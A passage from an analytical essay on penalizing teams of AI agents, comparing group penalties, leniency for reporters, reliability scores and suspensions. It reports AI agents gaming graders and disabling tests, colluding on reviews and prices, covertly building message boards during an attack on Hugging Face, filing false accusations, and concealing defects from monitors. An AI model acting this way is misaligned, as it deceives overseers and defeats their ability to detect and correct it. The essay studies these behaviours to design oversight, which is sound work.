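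But a group penalty might restore marginal deterrence for agents that care about their teammates. The poisoned agents that gave up their runs did so partly to help others. If they had believed that tampering with the scorer would disqualify all the agents they were trying to help, they would still have had something to lose. An overseer could therefore use individual penalties for ordinary offenses and reserve a group penalty for the worst ones, though nobody has tested whether this works.

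### Why agents gave up their own scores

The poisoned agents had nothing to lose by helping, but that does not explain why they helped. One hypothesis is that OpenAI had trained the research model in teams, with each agent receiving the sum of all the agents' rewards. OpenAI had used team rewards years earlier for agents that played the video game Dota 2.

Summed rewards can teach an agent to sacrifice its own score. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving a task worth 1 point, so that the team can expect 0.5 points in total. One agent gives up its own attempt to gather information that raises the other four agents' chances to 15%. The team can now expect 0.6 points, so training on the sum will reinforce the sacrifice, whereas training each agent on its own reward would discourage it. In general, if an agent's own chance of success is *p* and its sacrifice raises the chance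 of each of its *n* − 1 teammates by *d*, the sacrifice increases the total when

(*n* − 1)*d* > *p*

With 700 agents and a *p* of 10%, *d* needs to be only about 0.014 percentage points. The agents in the incident did not share their scores, so on this hypothesis they were following a habit from training that no longer benefited them. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI had some details of the model's training removed from METR's report.

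A second possibility is that the agents were following instructions. A sub-agent in training may learn to do whatever the agent in charge asks, without working out how its job helps the team. On the message board, an agent called PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments, and METR notes that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. One agent reasoned that the coordinator assumed the agent would sacrifice itself, and that "We should obey collective."

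The two explanations predict different behavior. If agents learned from summed rewards, they should volunteer when they expect their sacrifice to help the group a lot. If they were following instructions, they should volunteer when another agent tells them to, even if the benefit is small. METR's report contains examples of both. The first volunteers acted on 49903's suggestion without being assigned to and described their actions as altruistic, and 49903 itself weighed the benefit against the risk. Later volunteers often gave in after a recruiter pressured them.

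OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the agents began working together because they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was missing. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems, and others found the notes and realized they were not alone. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation accounts well for why the agents looked for one another. It does not by itself explain why an agent would give up its own score, so it may need to be combined with one of the other two explanations.

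Which explanation is right affects the choice of penalty. Agents that learned to value the group's total reward would have a strong reason to avoid a group penalty. Agents that simply follow instructions might ignore the penalty if a coordinator told them to go ahead, so the overseer would do better to control who can instruct them. If the behavior is a habit left over from training, a penalty announced just before a job may have little effect.

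### Cheating and resistance among 100 mathematics agents

A group of agents at Google DeepMind divided much more evenly. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues, describes 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and working on 71 mathematical problems. Clark (2026) summarizes the results in *Import AI 472*. The agents could talk on a public board or in private messages, and every proof the automatic grader accepted appeared in a shared library. Under their instructions, any attempt to get around the grader would earn "zero credit".

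The agents honestly solved 37 problems in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader and submitted fake proofs, which appeared in the library, where other agents could study them. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused, and warned others or complained | 24% |
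| Never noticed | 62% |

The threat of zero credit failed because agents saw others cheat without losing anything. One agent concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The scoring rule made things worse, because each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof. An honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and lose it to one that cheated, which drove some agents to cheat after they had at first refused. The same pattern appeared in repeated runs.

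Penalizing all 100 agents would have punished 86 that did not cheat. Of these, 62 did not know about the cheating, so they could not have done anything about it. The other 24 had resisted without the threat of a group penalty, but they had no way to remove a fake proof or penalize the agent that submitted it, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run. Levinson's argument for group penalties assumes that members can both identify and control an offender, but these agents could not control one. Clark reports that Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving such groups graduated sanctions and ways to resolve disputes.

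The agents at DeepMind had a channel for reporting bugs and grievances among their tools, which may be why they complained more than those at OpenAI. Some of the OpenAI agents that thought about reporting what they saw noted that they had no user to tell.

Cheating can spread even when the overseer catches it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and only a forbidden trick could pass it. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

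In another experiment, an AI reviewer examined the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record copied it, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. The record included the method of cheating as well as the rejection. Okamoto and colleagues found that news of another company's fine made some models far more obedient, but that news did not include a method to copy. An overseer who announces a penalty to the group should therefore leave out the details of the offense.

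Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. When a team's record contained one cheater's work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Cheating also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anyone relying on agents to police one another would therefore need to know which models were in the group and whether they could warn the others before the first cheat was accepted.

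### Collusion that outlasted its reward

Once agents are used to breaking a rule together, a penalty may come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked short programs for bugs and then judged each other's work. The rule was to accept a partner's work only after reading its complete log. But the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and the agents' messages could hold only 200, so agents could obey only by rejecting everything. An agent earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the true quality of the work, which was usually good, so accepting usually earned the points.

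Cahyono counted a pair of agents as colluding when both accepted. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs that had colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The rewards stopped, and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
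| Each improper acceptance lost 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The rewards stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The figures are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.)

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence against penalties than it appears, because the penalty did little more than cancel the reward. An agent that was 90% sure of its partner's work could expect to lose 1 point by accepting it (9 points minus a 10-point penalty) and to gain 1 point by rejecting it, so obeying the rule was only 2 points better. If it was 99% sure, the difference was 0.2 points. A much larger penalty might have worked. The agents also had only four rounds to notice the change.

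The message naming the violation made a large difference to GPT-6-Luna, even though the penalty was the same. An overseer should therefore tell agents what a penalty is for. A group penalty is harder to explain, because the overseer can name the violation but not the agent that committed it, and an innocent agent may not know what it should have done differently.

Each agent in Cahyono's experiment lost points for its own acceptances but not for its partner's, so the result does not show how agents would respond to losing points for something a teammate did.

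Replacing one agent in a pair did not stop the other from misbehaving. When there was no reward, the new agent never accepted improperly, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, half of the GPT-6-Luna pairs with one new agent were colluding again within five rounds, compared with 2 of 15 pairs of two new agents. Penalizing one culprit by replacing it may therefore leave the remaining agents still misbehaving.

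Making the rule possible to obey worked best. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and then planted faulty work. The agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces. Vaid's agents and many of OpenAI's similarly faced a test that no honest work could pass. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. Before penalizing anyone, an overseer who finds that a whole team has broken a rule should check whether the team could have followed it.

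### Rivalry and agreement among Claude agents

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 show that instances of one model can work with or against one another, depending on their instructions. In the software-rewriting experiment, which ran 120 times with each of several models, three instances with conflicting tasks sabotaged one another. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three instances accepted, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the instances apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Instances of Mythos Preview, a very capable model, often locked the others out before making peace.

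When the agents' interests coincided, they cooperated against everyone else. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A group penalty gives agents a common interest in hiding offenses, and this result suggests they might cooperate to hide them even without private messages.

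A shared loss did not always restrain the agents, though. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. The congestion hurt every agent, much as a group penalty would. But nobody had announced this loss as a penalty, and an agent that held back alone would probably have gained nothing.

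### When copies count as one agent

If several copies of a model are one agent, a group penalty on them is an individual penalty on that agent, and it punishes no innocent members. Copies often make the same choices, which is some reason to think of them as one agent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the repository the same name.

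How many innocent agents a group penalty hits depends on how alike the agents' choices are. Suppose each of five copies of an agent disables a test in 10% of jobs. If they choose independently, at least one copy disables a test in 41% of jobs, and in those jobs an average of 3.8 of the five are innocent. If they always choose alike, a test is disabled in only 10% of jobs, and all five are guilty. Real teams will fall between these cases. A coder and a tester work from different instructions and text, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments.

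But agents that act alike can still fail to act for the group. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, but everyone does worse if all betray than if all cooperate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. A single agent trying to maximize the total reward would have cooperated. Each copy apparently treated the others' choices as fixed, even though they were about to make the same choice.

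Whether a group penalty deters agents depends on how they reason about their copies. If each agent takes its copies' choices as given, all five disabling tests is still an equilibrium under the penalty. If each agent instead reasons "whatever I decide, my copies will decide too", it compares the outcome when all five disable tests with the outcome when none do, and a penalty larger than its gain is enough to stop it.

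Overseers cannot assume that models will reason this way. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had four models play a game in which players contribute to a common fund. They told some models that they were playing against another AI agent and others that they were playing against themselves. The models that were told they were playing against themselves cooperated more in some settings and less in others.

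A more useful question is how much an agent cares about what happens to the others. Suppose it minds a point lost by a teammate *w* times as much as a point of its own. A penalty of *P* on each of *n* agents then weighs on it as much as an individual penalty of

*P* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*w*]

Suppose each member of a team of five loses *P*, and the culprit gives each teammate's loss a weight of *w* relative to its own. The total loss, as the culprit weighs it, is *P* if *w* is 0, 3*P* if *w* is 0.5 and 5*P* if *w* is 1. When *w* is 1, the culprit minds a teammate's loss as much as its own, so the overseer could take 5*P* from any single member with the same effect. Penalizing only one agent would not work on the twins that Arbel and colleagues imagine, who are content as long as either of them succeeds.

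Sharing the same weights does not determine *w*. The three instances in Anthropic's rewriting experiment had the same weights and attacked one another. On OpenAI's message board, instances of two different models worked together, and some gave up their scores for the others. Even on the message board, *w* varied from agent to agent, as 49903's withdrawal shows.

How much agents value one another may also change with experience. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could give points to one another or keep them. When giving left them with fewer points, merely belonging to a named group had little effect. Agents favored their own group mainly when they had seen its members favor one another, and they favored outsiders when they had seen their group do that. When the group betrayed them, they kept their points. After a scandal involving one member, that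 member received fewer points but the others did not. Agents that judge one another individually in this way would probably not regard a group penalty as punishment for something they themselves had done.

None of this matters in training, where a penalty changes the weights that all the copies share.

### No direct test so far

No published experiment seems to have compared group and individual penalties on language-model agents, but the most similar studies test parts of the idea.

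Some of the case for group penalties depends on members punishing one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents do this in a game that researchers had earlier run with people. Allowing punishment slightly lowered the agents' contributions instead of sustaining them. In some models, agents that contributed more received more punishment, although a 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish those that contributed less. Agents hardly ever retaliated, as the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it punished others in the next.

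*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a shared reward that agents lose when the group fails. The agents are arranged in a ring, and each is responsible for one case. An agent can answer an easy question about its own case, which earns 0.35 points, or give up 0.10 points to learn which option is unsafe for the next agent and pass on a warning. Helping leaves it 0.45 points worse off before counting the shared reward. The team's success is worth 0.50 points, so an agent that maximizes only its own reward should help only if that raises the chance of success by more than 90 percentage points. To test a group penalty, researchers would also need a version in which only the agent that failed to warn its neighbor loses the 0.50 points.

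## Alternatives in deployment: reports, individual records and suspending the group

Once agents are in use, an overseer often cannot replay a job or retrain the model. The overseer can still reward agents for reporting evidence, keep a record of how much to trust each agent, or suspend the whole group during an investigation.

### A race to report

Competition authorities often suspect companies of secretly fixing prices but cannot prove it, so many grant immunity from fines to the first company that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of MAN, which revealed a cartel of European truck makers and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Companies that cooperated later got smaller reductions. The paper proposes the same for AI agents, with full immunity for the first to hand over its logs and smaller reductions in penalties for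 those that do so later.

Suppose two of the five coding agents disabled a test together. As in the earlier examples, the overseer takes 10 points from each culprit it finds, and it finds 20% of disabled tests without a report and 90% with one. Only the first agent to report avoids the penalty.

| | The other culprit stays silent | The other culprit reports |
|---|---|---|
| **This culprit stays silent** | loses 2 | loses 9 |
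| **This culprit reports** | loses 0 | loses 4.5 |

(If both report, each is first half the time.)

Each culprit does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In Anthropic's experiments, agents ended up betraying one another in a repeated game of this kind, which is some reason to expect AI agents to report. But an agent has to know that it has something to confess, and agents that drifted into a joint habit during training may not know this.

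Immunity alone may not be enough if the culprit can offer a witness favors for its silence. In the earlier calculation, the overseer had to add a reward of more than 5 points to outweigh any such offer. But if the reward is too large, agents could gain by taking turns offending and reporting each other. If the culprit gains 1 point by disabling a test and loses 9 when reported, two agents that stage the offense gain overall once the reward exceeds 8 points. The reward therefore has to be more than 5 points but no more than 8. If the culprit gains 4 points or more from the offense, no reward can both outweigh the culprit's offer and discourage staging.

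Teammates may also retaliate against an agent that reports them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes a remedy that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for agents that set prices. The overseer promises to compensate the first agent that breaks a price agreement if the others then undercut it. In theory the promise alone breaks up the agreement, so the overseer never has to pay. For coding agents, the overseer could promise to review a reporter's changes itself if teammates stop approving them.

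In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a reporting scheme for robots and other physical machines. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the overseer can use these deposits to reward whoever exposes a violation. An agent that files a report pays another deposit, which it loses if the report proves invalid. In simulations and physical tests, the scheme suppressed collusion, and the agents performed about as well as agents that did not collude.

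The right deposit depends on how much an agent could gain from a false accusation. Suppose a successful report earns 6 points and the overseer believes 10% of false ones. A liar then earns 0.6 points per report on average but loses the deposit 90% of the time, so a deposit of more than 0.67 points makes lying unprofitable. If the accused is a rival and removing it is worth another 20 points to the liar, the deposit has to exceed 2.9 points.

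Colluding agents might also require each member to put up a deposit that it loses if it reports the others. The overseer's reward for reporting then has to exceed that deposit as well. Liu and colleagues also protect reporters with ring signatures, which prove that a message came from some member of a group without revealing which one, even to the overseer.

### Assigning teammates to check one another

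Many employers are allowed to penalize a worker only if they can prove that worker broke a rule. In *Individual accountability in teams*, Marx and Squintani (2009) showed that an employer under this restriction can still motivate a team by telling the workers to check one another, even though the employer expects none of them to do so.

Suppose two coding agents each have a bug to repair, and the software works only if both bugs are repaired. A repair takes 30 points of effort, and checking the other agent's repair takes 5. If the overseer assigns only the repairs, it cannot tell from a failure whether a given agent did its repair, so both skip the work.

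Now suppose the overseer assigns each of two agents a repair and a check of the other's repair. If the software fails, an agent that did both tasks would have proof that the other skipped its repair. An agent without such proof must have skipped its own repair or its check, so the overseer can penalize it for breaking its assignment without knowing which task it skipped.

If the software works, the overseer cannot tell whether anybody checked, and it penalizes nobody. Both agents then do best to make their repairs and skip the checks, so the team gets the benefit of monitoring without doing any. If the overseer were responsible for checking instead, it would have to carry out some checks, because otherwise its threat would not be credible.

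A penalty of 30 points is enough to make this an equilibrium, but the overseer should set it above 35. Below 35, there is another equilibrium in which both agents skip their repairs and one of them escapes the penalty by reporting the other.

In practice this scheme is close to a group penalty. If one agent skips its repair, its teammate also receives the full penalty unless it checked. But any agent can avoid the penalty by proving a teammate's fault, which gives witnesses a reason to report what they saw once the overseer knows about a failure.

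The scheme needs evidence that agents cannot fake and that can prove a teammate did not do its work. Evidence that can only prove good work is useless, because after a failure an agent that checked a teammate and found no good work to report looks the same as one that never checked. Accidents also weaken the argument, since a careful agent may have no culprit to expose. However, Marx and Squintani report that an earlier version of their model with random output gave similar results. The overseer also has to notice the failure. If an agent disables the test that would have revealed it, the work looks successful and no agent is penalized.

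Large teams are harder to manage this way because every agent must be responsible for checking every other. Five agents have 20 possible checks, and 100 agents have 9,900. If the overseer must set aside a budget for every check it assigns, and each repair is worth 100 points, the checks use up the whole gain of a team of 15. The threat of a penalty works on AI agents that reason about it beforehand, but an agent that learns only from penalties it has received would learn nothing from one the overseer never has to impose.

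### False reports and a record for each agent

Any system that acts on reports gives agents a way to harm one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how much agents use reports this way. Groups of agents competed at marketing products on social media, running chatbots or fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. In one version, the researchers made the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the competitions. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an overseer could remove agents, which then earned nothing more.

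Nobody had trained these bad agents to make false accusations, but they made them in the marketing and chatbot competitions, where removing any rival helped them. When the overseer removed every reported agent, it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing competition, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. Reports therefore seem more trustworthy when the offense harms the reporter than when the reporter gains from removing a competitor.

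Ye and Steinhardt then tried giving each agent a reliability score. If the overseer has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the score is

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused, and the overseer investigates when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger an investigation, while an agent with a poor record must report repeatedly or have other agents report too.

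An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. In the escalating version, each further false report therefore counts more than the last:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

With *k* set to 3, the two formulas give these scores:

| Agent's record | Plain score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false report | 0.50 | 0.33 |
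| 4 true and 4 false | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 20 true and 20 false | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Under the escalating formula, the agent in the last row would have to file 20 more reports against the same target before the overseer looked into them.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules in 12 settings, pairing each of the three competitions with each of four kinds of bad agent. The scores below measure how well each rule removed bad agents while keeping good ones. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better.

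| What the overseer does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Investigates first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Investigates, and removes the reporter if the report is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Uses plain reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Uses escalating reliability scores | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

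(The first three columns are for the bad agents trained on unrelated data.)

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that the researchers had told to abuse the system, scoring as high as 6.83. But it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or whose true report the investigator had wrongly rejected. The escalating score never removes an agent for a false report, but it makes the overseer less likely to act on that agent's next report. A bad agent is therefore removed only when others report it. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safest choice for an overseer that does not know what kind of bad agents it faces.

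A reliability score works only if agents keep the same identity over time. An agent whose score has fallen to 0.16 can get back to 0.67 by starting again under a new name, and an instance that exists for one task never builds up a record. An overseer of short-lived coding agents could instead keep a record for each combination of model and role. The score also conflicts with the anonymous reports that Liu and colleagues recommend, because an overseer cannot keep a record for a reporter it cannot identify. The overseer has to choose between protecting reporters from retaliation and learning which of them to believe. If reports are anonymous, it has to rely on the deposit instead of a record.

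### Rewarding decisions for their evidence

Judging agents by results can teach them to break a rule even if every judgment is accurate. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) demonstrated this with the same kind of game that Cahyono used. Because the complete log is too long to send, an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting its partner's work. But that work is correct 87% of the time, so an obedient agent is usually told that its verdict was wrong.

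The obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and wrongly accepting bad work loses a further *λ* points. If the partner is right with probability *p*, an agent that has not seen the log can expect

- *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*) points if it accepts
- (1 − *p*) − *p* points if it rejects

Accepting therefore pays better whenever

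*λ* < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, so the extra penalty has to exceed about 11.4 times the ordinary reward before accepting without evidence is no longer worthwhile. The required penalty grows as the agents improve, to 36 times the reward if the partner is right 95% of the time and 196 times if it is right 99% of the time. An overseer that relies on such a penalty would have to keep adjusting it, and the rare large losses would make training noisier.

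Luo and colleagues instead reward each verdict according to the evidence behind it.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Received the complete log, and the verdict is right | +1 | +1 |
| Received the complete log, and the verdict is wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Did not receive the complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is now better by 1 point without the log, however good the partner is. But a correct verdict reached with the log earns more than rejecting blindly, so the agent still has a reason to read it.

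They used these rewards to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 interactions of six rounds each. In new interactions of ten rounds, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. The agents' success at their own tasks hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%. When the complete log arrived, they accepted about as often as before. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent. An overseer could therefore train one reviewer without retraining the whole team.

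The same model does its own task and reviews its partner's, and training it only to review made it worse at the tasks. A third of the way through training, its success rate was 80.8% without a separate reward for task work and 86.7% with one.

Because the method uses GRPO, the penalty still cancels out if all four of the runs being compared accept without the log at the same point. This is a reason to start using the method before a bad habit becomes universal.

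For the five coding agents, the equivalent would be to reward a reviewer for approving a change only if the reviewer had first received the full test results. The overseer would not need to know who disabled a test to see that the reviewer had approved the change without those results. But a program outside the agents' control has to confirm that the results arrived, and the method does not suit rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. Even in games where the agents could send complete logs, trained agents accepted without one in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%, partly because the automatic check did not recognize reformatted logs.

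Training agents to obey a rule that makes no sense is also dangerous. In the main experiment, the trained agents could not receive any logs, so they rejected work that was usually correct. An overseer should first make the evidence available, as Cahyono did.

### Suspending the whole group

A suspension can limit the damage while the overseer works out whom to believe, even if it deters nobody. How much of the group to suspend depends on how much harm the culprit is doing. Suppose each of the five coding agents does 10 points of useful work an hour, and one of them, not yet identified, is also causing harm. The table shows the total loss per hour in work and damage.

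| What the overseer stops | If the harm is 20 points an hour | If it is 100 | If it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The likeliest culprit, correctly identified 72% of the time | 15.6 | 38 | 290 |
| All five agents | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only changes to the shared repository, which costs each agent 2 points of work | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suspending only the likeliest culprit is better than suspending all five agents if the harm is below about 143 points an hour. Above that rate, the expected harm from the 28% chance of suspending the wrong agent outweighs the work lost in a full suspension. A narrow restriction is better than either if the overseer knows how the harm is happening, because the overseer can block that route for all five agents and let them continue their other work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests a similar scale for individual offenders,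 from limited access under closer supervision, through a temporary ban, to a permanent one. It also recommends that people keep the power to freeze the whole system.

#### How OpenAI stopped a model family

OpenAI took increasingly broad measures against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using a package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping the evaluation. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after it failed, and later rebuilt it. This happened to erase the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

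OpenAI took much stronger action after another alert on July 19. It stopped the evaluation and, on July 20, cut off outgoing network access for all work in that research environment. By July 23, it had shut down every known job using the research model's family and locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, staff found and shut down a version they had missed.

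OpenAI did not try to sort guilty runs from innocent ones first. Some agents had refused to take part in the attack, and many others had never found the message board. But all runs of a model share its weights, so one run's good behavior was weak evidence about what the next would do. Sorting the runs would also have taken time. OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

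The costs and delays caused by such measures are hard to separate from those of OpenAI's other safety work. OpenAI says the wider effort came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also rated the cyber risk of Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, as "Critical". The August pause was therefore not simply a longer version of the July shutdown.

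#### What a rollback has to undo

A suspension only postpones the harm unless the overseer changes something before the agents resume. The overseer can restore the repository to the last version from before the offense, which requires knowing when the offense happened but not who committed it. This also removes good work done since then, but the overseer can put back each change that passes a set of hidden tests. A rollback cannot recall an email or recover stolen data.

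Restoring the files may not be enough if the agents remember what they were doing. After the agents' rewards had stopped, Cahyono deleted different parts of memory from pairs that had been colluding.

| What he deleted from both agents' memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
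| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |

(The figures are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted work without the required log.)

Only a full memory deletion worked on all three models, so an overseer that resets a group should clear everything the agents remember of the job. Even that fails if the agents are still rewarded for accepting. When the rewards continued, all 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five rounds of losing their entire memory. Collusion also returned within five rounds in 69 of the 90 runs that paired a colluding agent with a new agent running a different model.

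Habits can also persist in a model's weights. The agents that rebuilt OpenAI's message board ran on a model trained while an earlier board existed, so erasing that board did not erase whatever the model had learned from it. This is a good reason to stop the model and its derivatives rather than only the agents seen misbehaving.

### When a suspension gives agents a reason to hide

Agents that expect a suspension may conceal an offense to avoid it, just as a group penalty can make a witness keep quiet. They have a reason to do so if they want to finish their work and would lose little by hiding the offense. If hiding it lowers the chance of discovery from 20% to 5%, and a suspended agent loses 10 points, perhaps because it misses its deadline, then hiding the offense saves the agent 1.5 points on average. But if the overseer keeps the agent's work and extends the deadline, so that a suspended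 agent loses only 1 point, hiding the offense saves just 0.15 points.

A suspension does not have to deter misbehavior, so it can be milder than an effective penalty. Announcing it as a punishment, or making it longer than the investigation requires, removes this advantage.

A suspension can even encourage agents to report if reporting shortens it. Suppose the agents lose 10 hours when the overseer discovers a disabled test by itself, but only 1 hour when an agent reports exactly what to repair. With the same chances of discovery as before, 20% without a report and 90% with one, a witness can expect to lose 2 hours if it stays silent and 0.9 hours if it reports. If the suspension lasted 10 hours either way, a witness that reported could expect to lose 9 hours.

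Compensating agents for the shutdown of a whole model family is harder. An agent that cares whether its model stays in use could lose a great deal, and no extended deadline would make up for that. OpenAI's agents had no announced policy of this kind to react to, but later models may learn from published accounts what happened to that family. An overseer could reduce the incentive to hide by promising to keep the weights and review each use separately. OpenAI took this approach when it moved the model into restricted storage and began deciding case by case what to allow again.

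If the overseer later uses the agents' runs for training, it should leave out any it interrupted. Scoring them as failures would turn the suspension into a group penalty, and training would then favor teams whose offenses went undiscovered.

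## Testing a penalty rule before relying on it

An overseer will probably judge a new penalty by whether detected offenses fall, which can happen because agents behave better or because they hide their offenses better. Suppose the overseer gives teams 10,000 coding jobs before introducing the penalty and 10,000 afterwards.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in which an agent disables a test | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |
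| Share of these that the overseer detects | 50% | 20% |
| Detected offenses | 100 (1.0%) | 60 (0.6%) |
| Undetected offenses | 100 | 240 |

The overseer sees offenses fall by 40%, when they have actually risen by half. False alarms blur the picture further. If *v* is the true rate of violations, *d* the share of them that the overseer detects and *f* the share of honest jobs that it wrongly flags, the rate it observes is

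*vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*

With an *f* of just 1%, about half of the alarms before the penalty would be false.

This problem also occurs outside AI. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that when outsiders see only how many offenses a supervisor detects, very different levels of misbehavior can produce the same figures. For AI training, Zhou and Tao (2026) report in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that runs differing only in their random seed ended with the same near-zero reading on a monitor, although one model cheated in 16% of its answers and another in 94%.

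The remedy is to report the true rate and the detection rate separately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) does this for a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Counting only the denials the monitor caught would have put the rate at about 22%.

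Competition authorities can't count the cartels they miss, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, had to infer the effect of leniency for early confessors from 20 years of cartel cases and a model of how cartels behave. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. An overseer of AI agents can test a penalty rule more easily because it can stage offenses.

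### Planting failures

The tester needs to know more than the overseer, so the tester gives each of the five coding agents its own account and records every edit, but shows the overseer only the usual log from a shared account. The tester can then plant two kinds of problem.

The first is a temptation, in which the tester puts a difficult bug in the software, along with an automatic test that catches it, and records whether an agent repairs the bug, reports it or disables the test. This measures how often agents break the rule. Agents that cannot repair the bug need an honest alternative, such as reporting it. Otherwise, the tester will mostly learn what agents do when they cannot obey the rule.

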